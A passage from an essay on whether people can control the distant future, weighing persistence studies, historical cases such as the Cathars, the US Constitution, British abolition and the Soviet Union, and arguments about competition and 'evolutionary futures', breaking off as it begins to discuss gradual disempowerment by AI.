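Conley and Kelly also added a smooth surface to the regressions to absorb broad geographical patterns, and calculated the margin of error from a few large regions, usually four, instead of from hundreds of towns. With these changes, only two of the 30 effects were significant at the 5% level, and the same two passed the placebo test at that level. Two more were significant at the 10% level. Only one effect passed the synthetic-outcome test, with a probability of 4.7%. It came from a paper that Voth co-wrote on the Spanish Inquisition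 and modern incomes. This effect was indistinguishable from zero under another method of combining the regions.

The Prussian case shows where the two sides differ. With the original controls, Conley and Kelly's placebo test supports Voth's claim that random maps hardly ever predict the outcome better than Protestantism does. Adding the smooth surface shrinks the estimated effect by only about a sixth, but the margin of error from large regions is so much wider that an effect of this size would turn up by chance about 12% of the time.

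Only two of the 30 effects passed, but some of the other 28 may still be real. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to pass, so many real but modest effects would fail. Conley and Kelly make a similar point about the legacies of history: "we just cannot tell with the data at hand." They also found that the effects were unstable, which is harder to explain away. In 18 of 27 studies, at least one region showed an effect in the opposite direction from the whole sample.

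Under the stricter method, the plough result would arise by chance 18% of the time. The mistrust result would do so 58% of the time after Conley and Kelly added controls for three areas in and around western Nigeria. But for mistrust they tested the ordinary regression, not the comparison between people who had moved. That comparison should suffer less from resemblance between neighbours because migration scatters people with the same ancestry, though their ancestral homelands still cluster. It is the best evidence that the slave trade had a lasting effect on trust, but it does not settle the question.

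### Eleven hundredths of a standard deviation

Sevilla pooled the results of the seven papers he reviewed and found an average correlation of 0.28 (standard error 0.13). The five papers that used natural experiments gave a pooled causal effect of 0.11 (standard error 0.02). He calls the pooling naive and says he deliberately picked the results that had best withstood his criticism.

The small standard error is misleading, because the figure of 0.11 is a rough guess based almost entirely on two cases. Sevilla weighted the five estimates by their precision, and on his figures two of them get about 99% of the weight. One is the effect of the slave trade on trust. The other comes from his reanalysis of a paper on Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages. He found that these cities were more likely to have won gold medals for resisting fascism in 1943–45, but the outcomes that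 the original paper emphasised didn't hold up well.

It is also easy to misread as 11% of the differences between places. In a regression with a single explanatory variable, and with both variables in standard deviations, the effect equals the correlation, and the share of the variance it explains is the square of the correlation:

0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, or about 1%

Exposure to the historical event explains about 1% of the variance, so other factors must account for the remaining 99%. A place with exposure one standard deviation above average would rank at about the 54th percentile instead of the 50th. The larger figure of 0.28, which includes correlations that may not be causal, corresponds to about 8% of the variance. The 1% is only a rough guide, because the calculation is less exact when a study uses several variables or an instrumental variable.

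The past as a whole could explain a large share of the differences between places today even if any single event explains only a small share. Thirty unrelated events that each explained 1% would together explain 30%. Persistence studies also can't detect anything that changed every place equally, because they work by comparing places. If the spread of farming altered all modern societies to the same degree, a regression across those societies would not detect its effect.

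### Fading, holding and coming back

Sevilla regards it as an open question whether these effects usually fade, hold steady or grow. Across his seven papers, longer gaps between exposure and outcome weren't associated with smaller effects, but seven very different studies are weak evidence. The medieval Italian cities differ in their wartime medals but not reliably in measures of civic life from the 2000s. The effect may have faded, or the measures may capture different things.

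Incomes give a clearer pattern. Voth reports that a country's income per person in 1500 explains about 20% of the variation in 1998. If the link kept weakening at the same rate, it would explain 4% after a thousand years and less than 0.2% after two thousand. Some of the link may not be a legacy of past wealth, since the same coasts and rivers could have made a country rich both times. Fortunes have also reversed dramatically. China and the Islamic world once led Europe in technology, and the Caribbean sugar islands were among the richest places on earth.

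Copying from parent to child seems too weak to preserve a trait for centuries on its own. Voth cites a German study in which parents' attitudes explained 7 to 11% of the variation in their children's trust and willingness to take risks, a correlation of about 0.3. Over four generations, roughly a century, the correlation would shrink to 0.3^4, or less than 0.01. Transmission can be stronger than this. For example, grandchildren resemble their grandparents in income and social status more than this multiplication predicts. Neighbours, schools and laws may also preserve a group's habits when individual families depart from them.

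Some effects last because they are expensive to undo. After the Roman Empire fell, towns in Britain collapsed, and new ones later grew up in places with better access to rivers and the sea. French towns survived and stayed where they were, even when a better site was available. Other effects can fade. In Germany, medieval pogroms predicted later antisemitism less well in towns that had received many immigrants in the nineteenth century, and in old trading cities, where prejudice was bad for business.

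An effect can also seem to vanish and then return. Ottoman armies devastated parts of Austria on their way to Vienna in 1529 and 1683. During the twentieth century, the towns they had attacked were no more right-wing than others. That changed after 2005, when the far-right Freedom Party began campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union and did especially well in those towns. Modern politicians had revived the memory because it was useful to them. Someone who compared only recent votes with the locations of the attacks would wrongly infer that hostility had continued for five centuries.

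### Effects that nobody wanted

Even if all these effects were real, almost none would be a case of control, because the people who caused them had other aims. Slave raiders wanted captives to sell and had no interest in how much Africans would trust their neighbours in 2005. Farmers adopted the plough to grow food. Ottoman commanders wanted to capture Vienna, and could not have intended their attacks to win votes for a later Austrian party that opposed Turkey.

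The Jesuit missions in South America come closer to an exception. The missionaries did set out to educate their converts, and Felipe Valencia Caicedo found higher levels of education near the old missions some 250 years later. But under Conley and Kelly's method, a link with literacy this strong would arise by chance about half the time. Also, after Spain and Portugal expelled the Jesuits in the eighteenth century, the order could no longer correct anything that went wrong there.

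Persistence studies start from a modern difference and look for an old cause, so they rarely record what people at the time were trying to achieve. Testing whether people can control the distant future would mean starting with their aims and comparing them with the results.

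## Have people who set out to redirect history got what they wanted?

Pope Innocent III, the framers of the American constitution, the British abolitionists and the Bolsheviks all recorded their aims before anyone knew the outcome, so we can compare those aims with the results.

### The destruction of Catharism

The Cathars were Christian dissenters in southern France and northern Italy. Catholic writers reported that they believed in two gods, a good one in heaven and an evil one who ruled the present world. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched the Albigensian Crusade to eradicate the Cathars from Languedoc, the region around Toulouse. The crusaders sacked the town of Béziers that summer. Some sources put the dead at 20,000, though National Geographic's *Who were the Cathars?* says the figure may be exaggerated.

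Catharism survived twenty years of war. The crusade against it ended with a treaty in April 1229, and in the 1230s the papacy turned to inquisitors. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation* describes how they worked. The pope appointed each inquisitor to a particular area and empowered him to bring charges without waiting for a private accuser. A trial typically began with a period of voluntary denunciation. The inquisitor interrogated suspects, tried to make them renounce their heresy, and sentenced those he found guilty. No central office coordinated the inquisitors, who adapted to local conditions and worked with bishops and secular rulers.

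In 1244 a royal army took the castle of Montségur after a nine-month siege, and about 210 Cathars who refused to recant were burned to death below it. Guillaume Bélibaste, often called the last Cathar *perfect* (a fully initiated member) in Languedoc, was burned at the stake in 1321. By 1350, according to MacAskill's Forethought essay, Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

Innocent's narrow aim was therefore met almost completely, though he died in 1216 and saw little of it. He left an organisation whose later leaders wanted the same thing and could change their methods when the first one failed. In Dennett's terms, the papacy was still in control a century after Innocent's death.

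The Cathar example calls for caution for two reasons. MacAskill writes that the crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, but that can't be a count of Cathars alone, because the crusaders also killed Catholics in the towns they stormed. Also, few Cathar texts survive, so most of what historians know comes from the Cathars' enemies, and some historians doubt that an organised Cathar church ever existed. If they are right, the inquisitors had an easier task than destroying a real church, because they had partly imagined their target.

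Innocent's wider aim of uniting Christendom under Rome failed. The Waldensians, whom the inquisitors also pursued, held out in the Alps and still exist. In the sixteenth century Nîmes and Montauban, both in or near the old Cathar country, became Protestant strongholds. The most durable political result, which Innocent had not set out to produce, was that the county of Toulouse passed to the French crown in 1271.

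### The United States Constitution

In early 1787, John Adams, then in London, predicted that America's institutions would last for thousands of years. The convention that wrote the federal Constitution was still months away, and he had the state constitutions in mind. In the same passage, which Assadi quotes, Adams warned that if these institutions set out wrong, they would return to the right path only by accident. Nine of the eleven states that had written constitutions at the time have since replaced them. New Hampshire and Massachusetts still use theirs, and Adams was the main author of the Massachusetts constitution.

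Half of all national constitutions are gone within nineteen years, but the U.S. Constitution has lasted more than two centuries. Its preamble says the framers wanted to "secure the Blessings of Liberty to ourselves and our Posterity". They expected to have made mistakes, so they included a way to correct them. Under Article V, two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, so any thirteen of the fifty can block a change. Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states, which have ratified 27.

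The framers tried to exempt two things from this rule. No amendment could affect the slave trade before 1808, and no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The first protection expired, and Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it could. The second still holds, but its effect has changed because state populations have become more unequal. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, while California now has nearly seventy times as many as Wyoming, and each state has two senators.

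Later generations overturned a good deal of what the framers had decided:

- The original text required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, after a civil war.
- State legislatures originally chose the senators. Since 1913 the voters have done so.
- Alexander Hamilton expected presidential electors to use their own judgement. Political parties soon turned them into people who vote as promised, and no amendment was needed for that.

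The Southern states would never have ratified an amendment to end slavery in peacetime. The Union had to defeat them first, so the end of slavery is weak evidence that the amendment rule works well.

MacAskill suggests that the founders may have made some of their liberal values persist, "in modified but recognisable form", for more than 250 years. It seems fair to say they had that influence, but whether they controlled the outcome depends on how much change "recognisable" allows. Much of what Americans now regard as constitutional liberty, such as the right to equal protection from one's own state government, comes from the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868. The system of government designed in 1787 has survived better than the framers' purposes. It is also not entirely clear whose purposes to use as the standard, since the framers disagreed with each other. James Madison, for example, fought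 against giving states equal votes in the Senate, which is now the part of the Constitution hardest to change.

### The campaign against slavery

In 1787 a small group in London founded a society to abolish the British slave trade. Most Britons who thought about the trade at all had regarded it as unalterable, according to Wyman-McCarthy (2023), *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. Within a few years the country was full of antislavery pamphlets, poems and sermons. Local groups flooded Parliament with petitions, and many families stopped buying slave-grown sugar. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. For decades afterwards, Britain used diplomats and warships to press other countries to give up the trade.

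The campaigners got the result they asked for and eventually much more. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, although it continues in secret. But events did not follow their plan. The historian Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that most of them expected slavery to fade away once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they tried a register of slaves to prevent smuggling, then a programme to make slavery gentler, which Caribbean slaveholders refused to follow in any meaningful way. They pushed for emancipation only after that, at first gradual and later immediate. Their expectations were still low. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, one of their leaders, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within seventy years, but it took only nine.

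Most people now would also call the terms of abolition unjust. Britain paid the slaveholders £20 million and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved, who had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. European governments later used the suppression of slavery to justify colonising Africa. Brown adds that the campaigners hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted.

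### Might abolition never have happened?

If slavery was dying anyway, abolitionists did little more than hasten its end. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams made the best-known case for this view, arguing that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free trade was replacing protected colonial markets.

Most historians have abandoned the first half of that argument. Seymour Drescher showed in the 1970s that the British slave system was still expanding when Parliament acted. According to The New York Review of Books, the West Indies' share of British overseas trade rose to a peak in the early nineteenth century, and naval power had given Britain the chance of a near-monopoly of the slave trade. Abolition was also expensive. MacAskill writes that the compensation equalled 40% of the Treasury's annual spending, the price of sugar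 rose by about half, and the campaign against other countries' slave trades took almost 2% of national income a year from 1807 to 1867. Britain would hardly have spent so much to end a system that was already failing.

A narrower economic argument has held up better. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2001) maintains that a crisis among sugar planters was critical to the timing of abolition in 1807, a case David Beck Ryden later developed in a book. A reviewer for the German history review journal sehepunkte (2009) found it plausible, but noted that it depends heavily on inferring what official speeches left unsaid, and that economic arguments for abolition played little part in the Commons debates. Even if Ryden is right and the slump explains why Parliament acted in 1807 rather than 1797, it doesn't follow that Parliament would have acted without a campaign.

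In other accounts, abolition was likely for reasons that had little to do with sugar. In *‘Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries’*, James Walvin and Nicholas Radburn each describe changes that were already under way. Walvin sees the campaign as part of a much broader turn against cruelty, which also affected criminal punishment, military discipline and blood sports. Radburn acknowledges the role of religious revival but adds that trade with India was overtaking Caribbean slavery, so Britain could end slavery without endangering its empire. In the same collection, Gelien Matthews stresses the revolts in Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica, which abolitionists cited in Parliament as proof that slavery was unsafe to keep.

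The historian David Eltis argues that once people accepted that everyone had a right not to be coerced, consistency pushed them to abolish slavery. MacAskill replies that societies can live with an inconsistency for a very long time. The United States conscripted almost two million men for the war in Vietnam, and Mississippi ran a prison farm on the model of a slave plantation well into the twentieth century. France had antislavery thinkers too, yet its first abolition, in 1794, lasted only eight years before Napoleon reversed it.

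Christopher Leslie Brown is the main source for the view that abolition might not have happened. In his account, the American Revolution was decisive because it divided the people who profited from slavery. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. After losing the colonies, Britons were unusually ready to ask what was wrong with their empire, and opposing slavery became a way to show virtue. Most of them also gave up little by opposing it, since the slaves were on the other side of an ocean. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth.

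He thinks most of the improbability lay in a movement arising at all. Once it existed, in his view, some kind of law against the slave trade or slavery became "far more likely", because campaigners could keep trying until politics turned in their favour. This happened in 1806, when a short-lived ministry brought several opponents of the trade into office, and again after the electoral reform of 1832, both times for reasons that had almost nothing to do with slavery.

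Brown is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he rejects the idea that abolition was a natural part of modernisation but says he is not calling it "unlikely or highly contingent". He goes too far, though, in maintaining that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Enslaved people in Haiti overthrew slavery by revolution in the 1790s, and Vermont and Pennsylvania had begun to abolish it before the London society existed. These cases weaken the argument that everything depended on a few people in London, although Brown could answer that none of these places had Britain's naval power.

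Brown argues against the common suspicion that machines would have made slavery pointless sooner or later. He points out that slaveholders used people not only for field labour but also as servants, soldiers and officials, and for sex. He knows of no case in the Americas where slaveholders gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. But he concedes that abolition and the Industrial Revolution happened in the same country at about the same time, and that the link between them needs another generation of research.

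MacAskill draws the strongest conclusion, saying in *What We Owe the Future* that with a different history the modern world could have had widespread legal slavery. Schliesser (2022) complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that MacAskill's account of abolition is about moral persuasion and leaves out revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveowners. The American Civil War freed about four million people, and Schliesser doesn't recall the book mentioning it. He has a point about how abolition happened, but wars and revolutions are hardly more predictable than campaigns, so including them doesn't make abolition look inevitable.

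Suppose a ban on slavery lasts a thousand years. Its contingency, as MacAskill and colleagues define the term, is the share of that time in which slavery would have been legal without the abolitionist campaign. If the campaign brought the ban forward by fifty years, contingency is 50/1,000, or 5%. If slavery would otherwise have stayed legal throughout, contingency is 100%, and the campaign mattered twenty times as much. There is good evidence that abolition would have come some decades later without the campaign, but no comparable evidence that it would have come centuries later. As MacAskill says himself, abolition spread across the world in a single wave, so there is no second history to compare it with.

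Contingency doesn't automatically count in favour of control, either. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasises the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasises that of the activists' choices. If success depended on Britain losing its American colonies, the activists were lucky, since they had no say in that. On Shepherd's test of repeated trials, the same people with the same determination would have failed in many versions of the 1780s. The case for control rests more on the fact that they then kept campaigning for fifty years and changed their methods several times.

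### The Soviet Union and the new person

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in 1917, wanted a society without classes. Lenin expected the state to wither away eventually. They also wanted to produce better human beings. Leon Trotsky predicted in *Literature and Revolution* (1924) that the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. As late as 1961, the Communist Party promised in its programme that the living generation would see communism, with the groundwork finished by 1980.

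The Soviet Communist Party had more complete power over the people it wanted to change than any other group discussed here. It took over industry, forced peasants into collective farms, ran every school and newspaper, and closed most of the churches. Collectivisation led to a famine that killed millions. Stalin's Great Terror of 1936–38 killed around a million more, according to MacAskill. The state had still not withered away when the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries in December 1991.

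Some effects of the Russian Revolution lasted. The old nobility never recovered its position, and the Soviet government left behind an urban, industrial and almost entirely literate population. But other countries industrialised in the same century without communism, and Finland, which left the Russian Empire in 1917, became much richer than Russia.

There is less evidence that the Soviet state created the new kind of person it wanted. In the 1937 census, after twenty years of official atheism, more than half of those who answered the question about religion said they were believers. Stalin suppressed the results. In 1990 the economists Robert Shiller, Maxim Boycko and Vladimir Korobov telephoned people in Moscow and New York to ask them the same questions about fair prices, inequality and incentives. They reported in *Popular Attitudes Toward Free Markets* (1991) that the answers were broadly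 similar.

East Germany, which had communist rule for forty years, provides better evidence of change. Most people there still belong to no church. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that East Germans wanted more state support for citizens than West Germans did. They estimated that this difference would take one or two generations to disappear. So a government can shift what people believe, but this shift was modest compared with Trotsky's hopes, and it was already shrinking.

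Soviet leaders had the power and coordination that most people who try to redirect history lack, but they didn't know how to make a planned economy work as well as market economies, or how to raise children who would share the party's goals. By the late 1980s, even the top leaders had lost much of their faith in the Soviet project.

### Is it easier to destroy than to build?

The campaign against the Cathars destroyed their church for good, while the society that the Soviet Union's founders built collapsed after 74 years. Destruction is plausibly easier to make permanent. A church with no members and no books can't easily start again, so its destroyers can eventually stop, whereas a new society lasts only if each generation maintains what the last one made.

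MacAskill's list of purges doesn't fit the pattern, though. He gives it to show how often rulers try to entrench their views, but these attempts often failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and within a year of her death the country was officially Protestant again. Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass, but English Catholicism survived. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia, where most people are Buddhists today. A purge seems to have a lasting effect only if it destroys its target almost completely, and that took the Catholic Church well over a century in one region of Europe.

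It is also easier to destroy an organisation than the demand it met. Religious dissent returned to Languedoc as Protestantism. Legal slavery ended, but forced labour returned in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union, which had promised to end exploitation, sent millions of people to labour camps.

### Do general rules outlast detailed plans?

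The American framers wrote a constitution of only about 4,500 words that left a lot of room for interpretation, and it is still in force. The abolitionists' demand was also simple, and a ban on owning people needs no revision when technology changes. Soviet planners, by contrast, set output targets for individual factories.

But some of the most specific rules in the Constitution have never changed, such as the minimum age of 35 for presidents and the two senators for each state. Courts can hardly reinterpret a number, and small states have every reason to defend their equal share of the Senate. The Bolsheviks' general principles also fared no better than their specific targets.

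When general wording does last, it is partly because it can cover almost anything, which is also why the Founders Pledge objective could hardly go out of date. The Supreme Court read the same words, "equal protection of the laws", as allowing racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in public schools in 1954.

### Do projects last when later people have their own reasons to keep them?

The cases best fit the idea that people who try to redirect history tend to succeed when their project also serves other people's interests. The French crown helped to crush the Cathars and gained territory by it. America's two main parties disagree about nearly everything, but both have won elections under the same rules. Antislavery was useful to many people from the start. Brown thinks that, with one exception, every early abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much.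 Evangelicals wanted to make piety respectable, and Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity as a group. Later governments found that opposing slavery was good for national pride and gave them an excuse to search other countries' ships. By 1991, in contrast, many of the officials who ran the Soviet republics could expect to do better as leaders of independent countries, and few of them defended the union.

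This explanation is almost too easy to apply. Anything that has lasted has had somebody who wanted to keep it, and a historian who knows the outcome can always find that person's reasons. A fair test would identify, before the outcome was known, who stood to gain. In 1975 that test would probably have led us to predict wrongly that the Soviet Union would last, since its officials appeared to have every reason to preserve the system that gave them their jobs.

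If the idea is right, it is only moderately encouraging for anyone who wants control. A founder can try to design something that later people will find useful, but those people will keep it for their own purposes and change it when their purposes change.

### The attempts nobody remembers

The selection effect that makes us overrate very old institutions applies here too, since all four attempts are famous. Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged bizarre protests against slaveholding, struck most people of his time as a crank, but MacAskill keeps a picture of him by his desk. Lay looks like a visionary because his cause won. Presumably many other eccentrics had equally firm convictions, but their causes went nowhere and they were forgotten. Large failures such as the Soviet Union do become famous, so the failures missing from the record are probably mostly small ones.

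The remedy would be to list attempts by their original aims and then see what became of them. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, does this for aims that can be reached quickly. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it reached its stated goal soon afterwards and had a discernible effect on the outcome. This is close to the definition of control, except that the result does not have to last. By that standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. Even this list leaves out movements that never grew large enough to be noticed, and a government that fell within two years of a protest may have given way to a worse one ten years later.

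To estimate how often people achieve long-run aims, someone could take every reform society founded in London in the 1780s, or every new religious movement in one province over a century, and follow each cause to the present. MacAskill, Brown and their critics all argue from individual cases instead, so we can't tell from their work whether one campaign in ten or one in ten thousand does as well as the abolitionists did.

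## Can anyone choose the future while competition continues?

Even a movement with clear aims and loyal successors has rivals. If the rivals' practices win them more land, money or followers, the movement may lose no matter what it decides. Some writers think this has happened so often that competition, rather than choice, has set the main course of history.

### How farmers displaced foragers

Their standard example is the spread of farming, which the geographer Jared Diamond called "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity.

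Early farmers could outnumber foragers yet eat worse, because their population grew until there was little food to spare for each person. A neighbouring band that preferred hunting and gathering could keep its better diet only while it held its territory.

The farmers' advantage didn't have to be large. Suppose their numbers grew just 0.1% a year faster than the foragers'. Over a thirty-year generation, the ratio of farmers to foragers would rise by about 3%, which hardly anyone would notice. After three thousand years, it would be twenty times what it was at the start. People made choices such as whether to plant a field or attack a village, but none of them was choosing between a world of foragers and a world of farmers.

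Assadi calls competition a plausible interpretation of the evidence, which includes genetic studies of how farming reached Europe. He doesn't treat it as settled.

### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls an outcome like this an evolutionary future: competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must differ significantly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied doesn't count, because they agreed to it. Competition that somebody sets up on purpose, such as an election, doesn't count either. An evolutionary future can be good or bad.

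Competition could settle the long-run future in two ways. If technology stops advancing, the practices that are most advantageous at that point may stay dominant indefinitely, because no new invention displaces them. Competition can also change what the competitors want. Assadi imagines a world run by digital minds that can easily copy themselves and adapt to their jobs. The most committed workers would multiply while the others dwindled. If the survivors could later stop competing and choose their future, they would choose it based on the values that competition had given them.

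### How much have people steered so far?

In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, Robin Hanson argues that people coordinate badly, especially over large distances and long periods, and that organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. He thinks today's world is "very nearly what it would be" if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. He compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night, who should look for rocks and work out which nearby spots are within reach instead of wondering which river would have been nicer.

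This claim concerns deliberate attempts, so unintended influence like that of Columbus doesn't contradict it. Hanson supports it only with these general limits on planning and coordination, and nobody can rerun history without the attempts to see what difference they made.

Assadi's examples of choice provide a partial test. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he considers nuclear power generally safer. They give up energy that could make their economies more competitive, and the pollution adds to their medical bills and reduces working hours. No rival has replaced them as a result. But these restrictions are only decades old, so they show that rich countries can tolerate a disadvantage for a while. They also mostly address present dangers, so they don't bear directly on what Hanson says about distant ancestors.

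Religions are a harder case for Assadi. He points out that someone in AD 600 trying to predict which state would control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Muhammad and his followers were trying to change what people believed, and most people in the region are Muslims today. The region would very likely be quite different if they had never tried.

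Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* describes religious and ideological proselytising as a fairly clear exception to the general neglect of the distant future, since groups make sacrifices now to gain members later. He would add that a lasting faith has beaten its rivals at winning and keeping converts. That is probably right, but a religion's success hardly depends on whether its holy day is Friday or Sunday, so its founders can settle that for a very long time. There is much less evidence that anyone has had a lasting choice about things that decide who wins, such as how a society feeds itself or fights.

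Assadi suspects that people today are unusually free to ignore competition, and that this freedom may not last. Average incomes are far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down. Technology also changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period don't have time to take over before the next one begins. If progress slows, they will have time. Birth rates are now falling in many countries, so the first argument depends on groups that keep having large families eventually outnumbering everyone else, which could take many centuries.

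In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson complains that most people who claim to care about the distant future argue about what they want and assume that somebody will be able to overrule competition. He observes that a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is less likely to survive for decades, so the further ahead people plan, the more they should worry about rivals. One reader of the post argued that we should instead concentrate on possible futures in which competition is weak, because fierce competition will produce much the same outcome whatever we do. That advice is good only if the outcome of fierce competition would be much the same whoever won.

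Hanson also thinks competition could produce planners. *Long Views Are Coming*, another of his posts, predicts that selection will eventually favour organisations that plan effectively over long timescales. This wouldn't require worldwide agreement, since each nation or firm would gain by learning to plan ahead. Someone would then control the future, but perhaps with aims that no one alive today shares. Hanson admits that this gives him pause.

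### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, and a strong advantage for defence. These conditions make it possible to choose the future, but they don't guarantee that anyone will.

A world government could ban a practice that benefits whoever adopts it but that hardly anyone wants everyone to adopt. States might create such a government voluntarily, though existing international bodies have far less power than it would need. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it concludes they are trying to build weapons, but it cannot force them to stop.

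One country might also conquer the rest if it became rich enough. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks too high, because Britain's economy grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Even a much richer country might not be able to conquer one with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of the influence.

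A world government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth can still support life.

Strong multilateral coordination means that independent actors agree to give up an advantage and keep to the agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were in danger of overfishing. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places, and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one place every day, so over the year everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers watched each other and enforced the rules without an outside authority. On a much larger scale, governments have cooperated to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

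Other agreements between states are harder, because nobody can make a powerful state keep its word. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of whatever is in dispute. But those resources would make the first country stronger, and it could then demand the rest, so the second country may prefer to fight at once.

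Technology might help. States could put large deposits in escrow and lose them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the machines. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write inspection software for nuclear disarmament that looked honest but would accept fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to make reliable promises by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because the systems may not be much better at understanding or rewriting their own neural networks than people are at understanding or rewriting their own brains.

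The third condition is defence-dominance, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it. A group could then keep an inefficient way of life without anyone else's agreement. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, for example, may have gone on foraging because farmers didn't yet have ships that could reach them. Some futurists think the distances in space could protect whole civilisations in the same way.

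### A minimum probability

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures of his own. Someone who put each factor at 0.7 would get 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%. This is a minimum because even a world government might fail to restrain competition. If they also saw a 20% chance that human extinction or an AI takeover would come first, the figure would fall to 0.343 × 0.8, or about 27%.

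To bring the minimum down to 5% with three equal factors, each would have to be about 0.37, which means each way out would have to be about 63% likely if the earlier ones failed. Alternatively, someone could be about 90% sure of one way out and leave the other two factors at 0.7. Assadi wants to show that people need quite confident beliefs of this kind before they can dismiss an evolutionary future.

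The weak point is the assumption that competition must prevail if all three conditions are missing. Assadi's own examples cast some doubt on this, since countries have restricted nuclear power for decades without a world government or a binding agreement that their rivals will do the same. If competition could stay weak for some other reason, or if it happened to favour what most people want, the true probability could be below 34%.

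Assadi also doubts that anyone can do much about the problem. He measures its tractability as how far people's best reasonable effort would reduce the probability of a bad evolutionary outcome, compared with no effort. If the effort cut the risk from 34% to 33%, tractability would be one percentage point. He expects the reduction to be small because the danger is greatest if decision-makers have little power over history, in which case they probably have little power to avert it.

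That is a good reason to distrust grand plans, but it assumes that leaders' influence over the distant future stays roughly constant. Leaders who have none in most centuries might still get one chance to agree on a durable treaty. The remedies also carry risks, since a world government could become a tyranny. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be better.

### Could deliberate steering overtake competition?

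Nick Bostrom argued for a singleton on similar grounds in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He worried that beings who gave up things such as play, art and humour might outcompete those who kept them. If so, people who valued these things could not protect them merely by continuing to enjoy them. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be for a singleton to change which traits were advantageous worldwide, for instance by taxing or restricting the ruthless competitors.

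Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than this suggests, because a singleton doesn't have to be a government. A strong enough agreement among independent states might qualify as a singleton.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas describe a broader shift, which they call the choice transition. In their account, physical processes gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to human culture, without foresight. Deliberate steering would be different because people could anticipate a new force, such as a technology or a kind of market, and decide whether to allow it before it became powerful. People now struggle to do this because they can't foresee enough, don't care enough about the long run, and don't coordinate well enough.

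All three are matters of degree, so people could improve at each. If a sufficiently powerful group made enough progress on them, it might be able to ensure that deliberate choices steer the future from then on. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters could do this, so a single ruler wouldn't be necessary. People could still make most decisions separately, as long as they could stop developments that none of them wanted.

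Cotton-Barratt and Douglas guess that some group will very probably make this transition eventually. The guess is hard to assess because they don't say how much foresight or coordination would be enough, and more may be needed as the world becomes more complicated. They expect AI to help with forecasting and negotiation but think it could also make competition fiercer and leave less room to steer the future.

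### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take up the second possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose their influence over the world even if no AI system rebels and there is no sudden leap in technology.

Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people even moderately well. People vote and choose what to buy, and institutions also depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse orders. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

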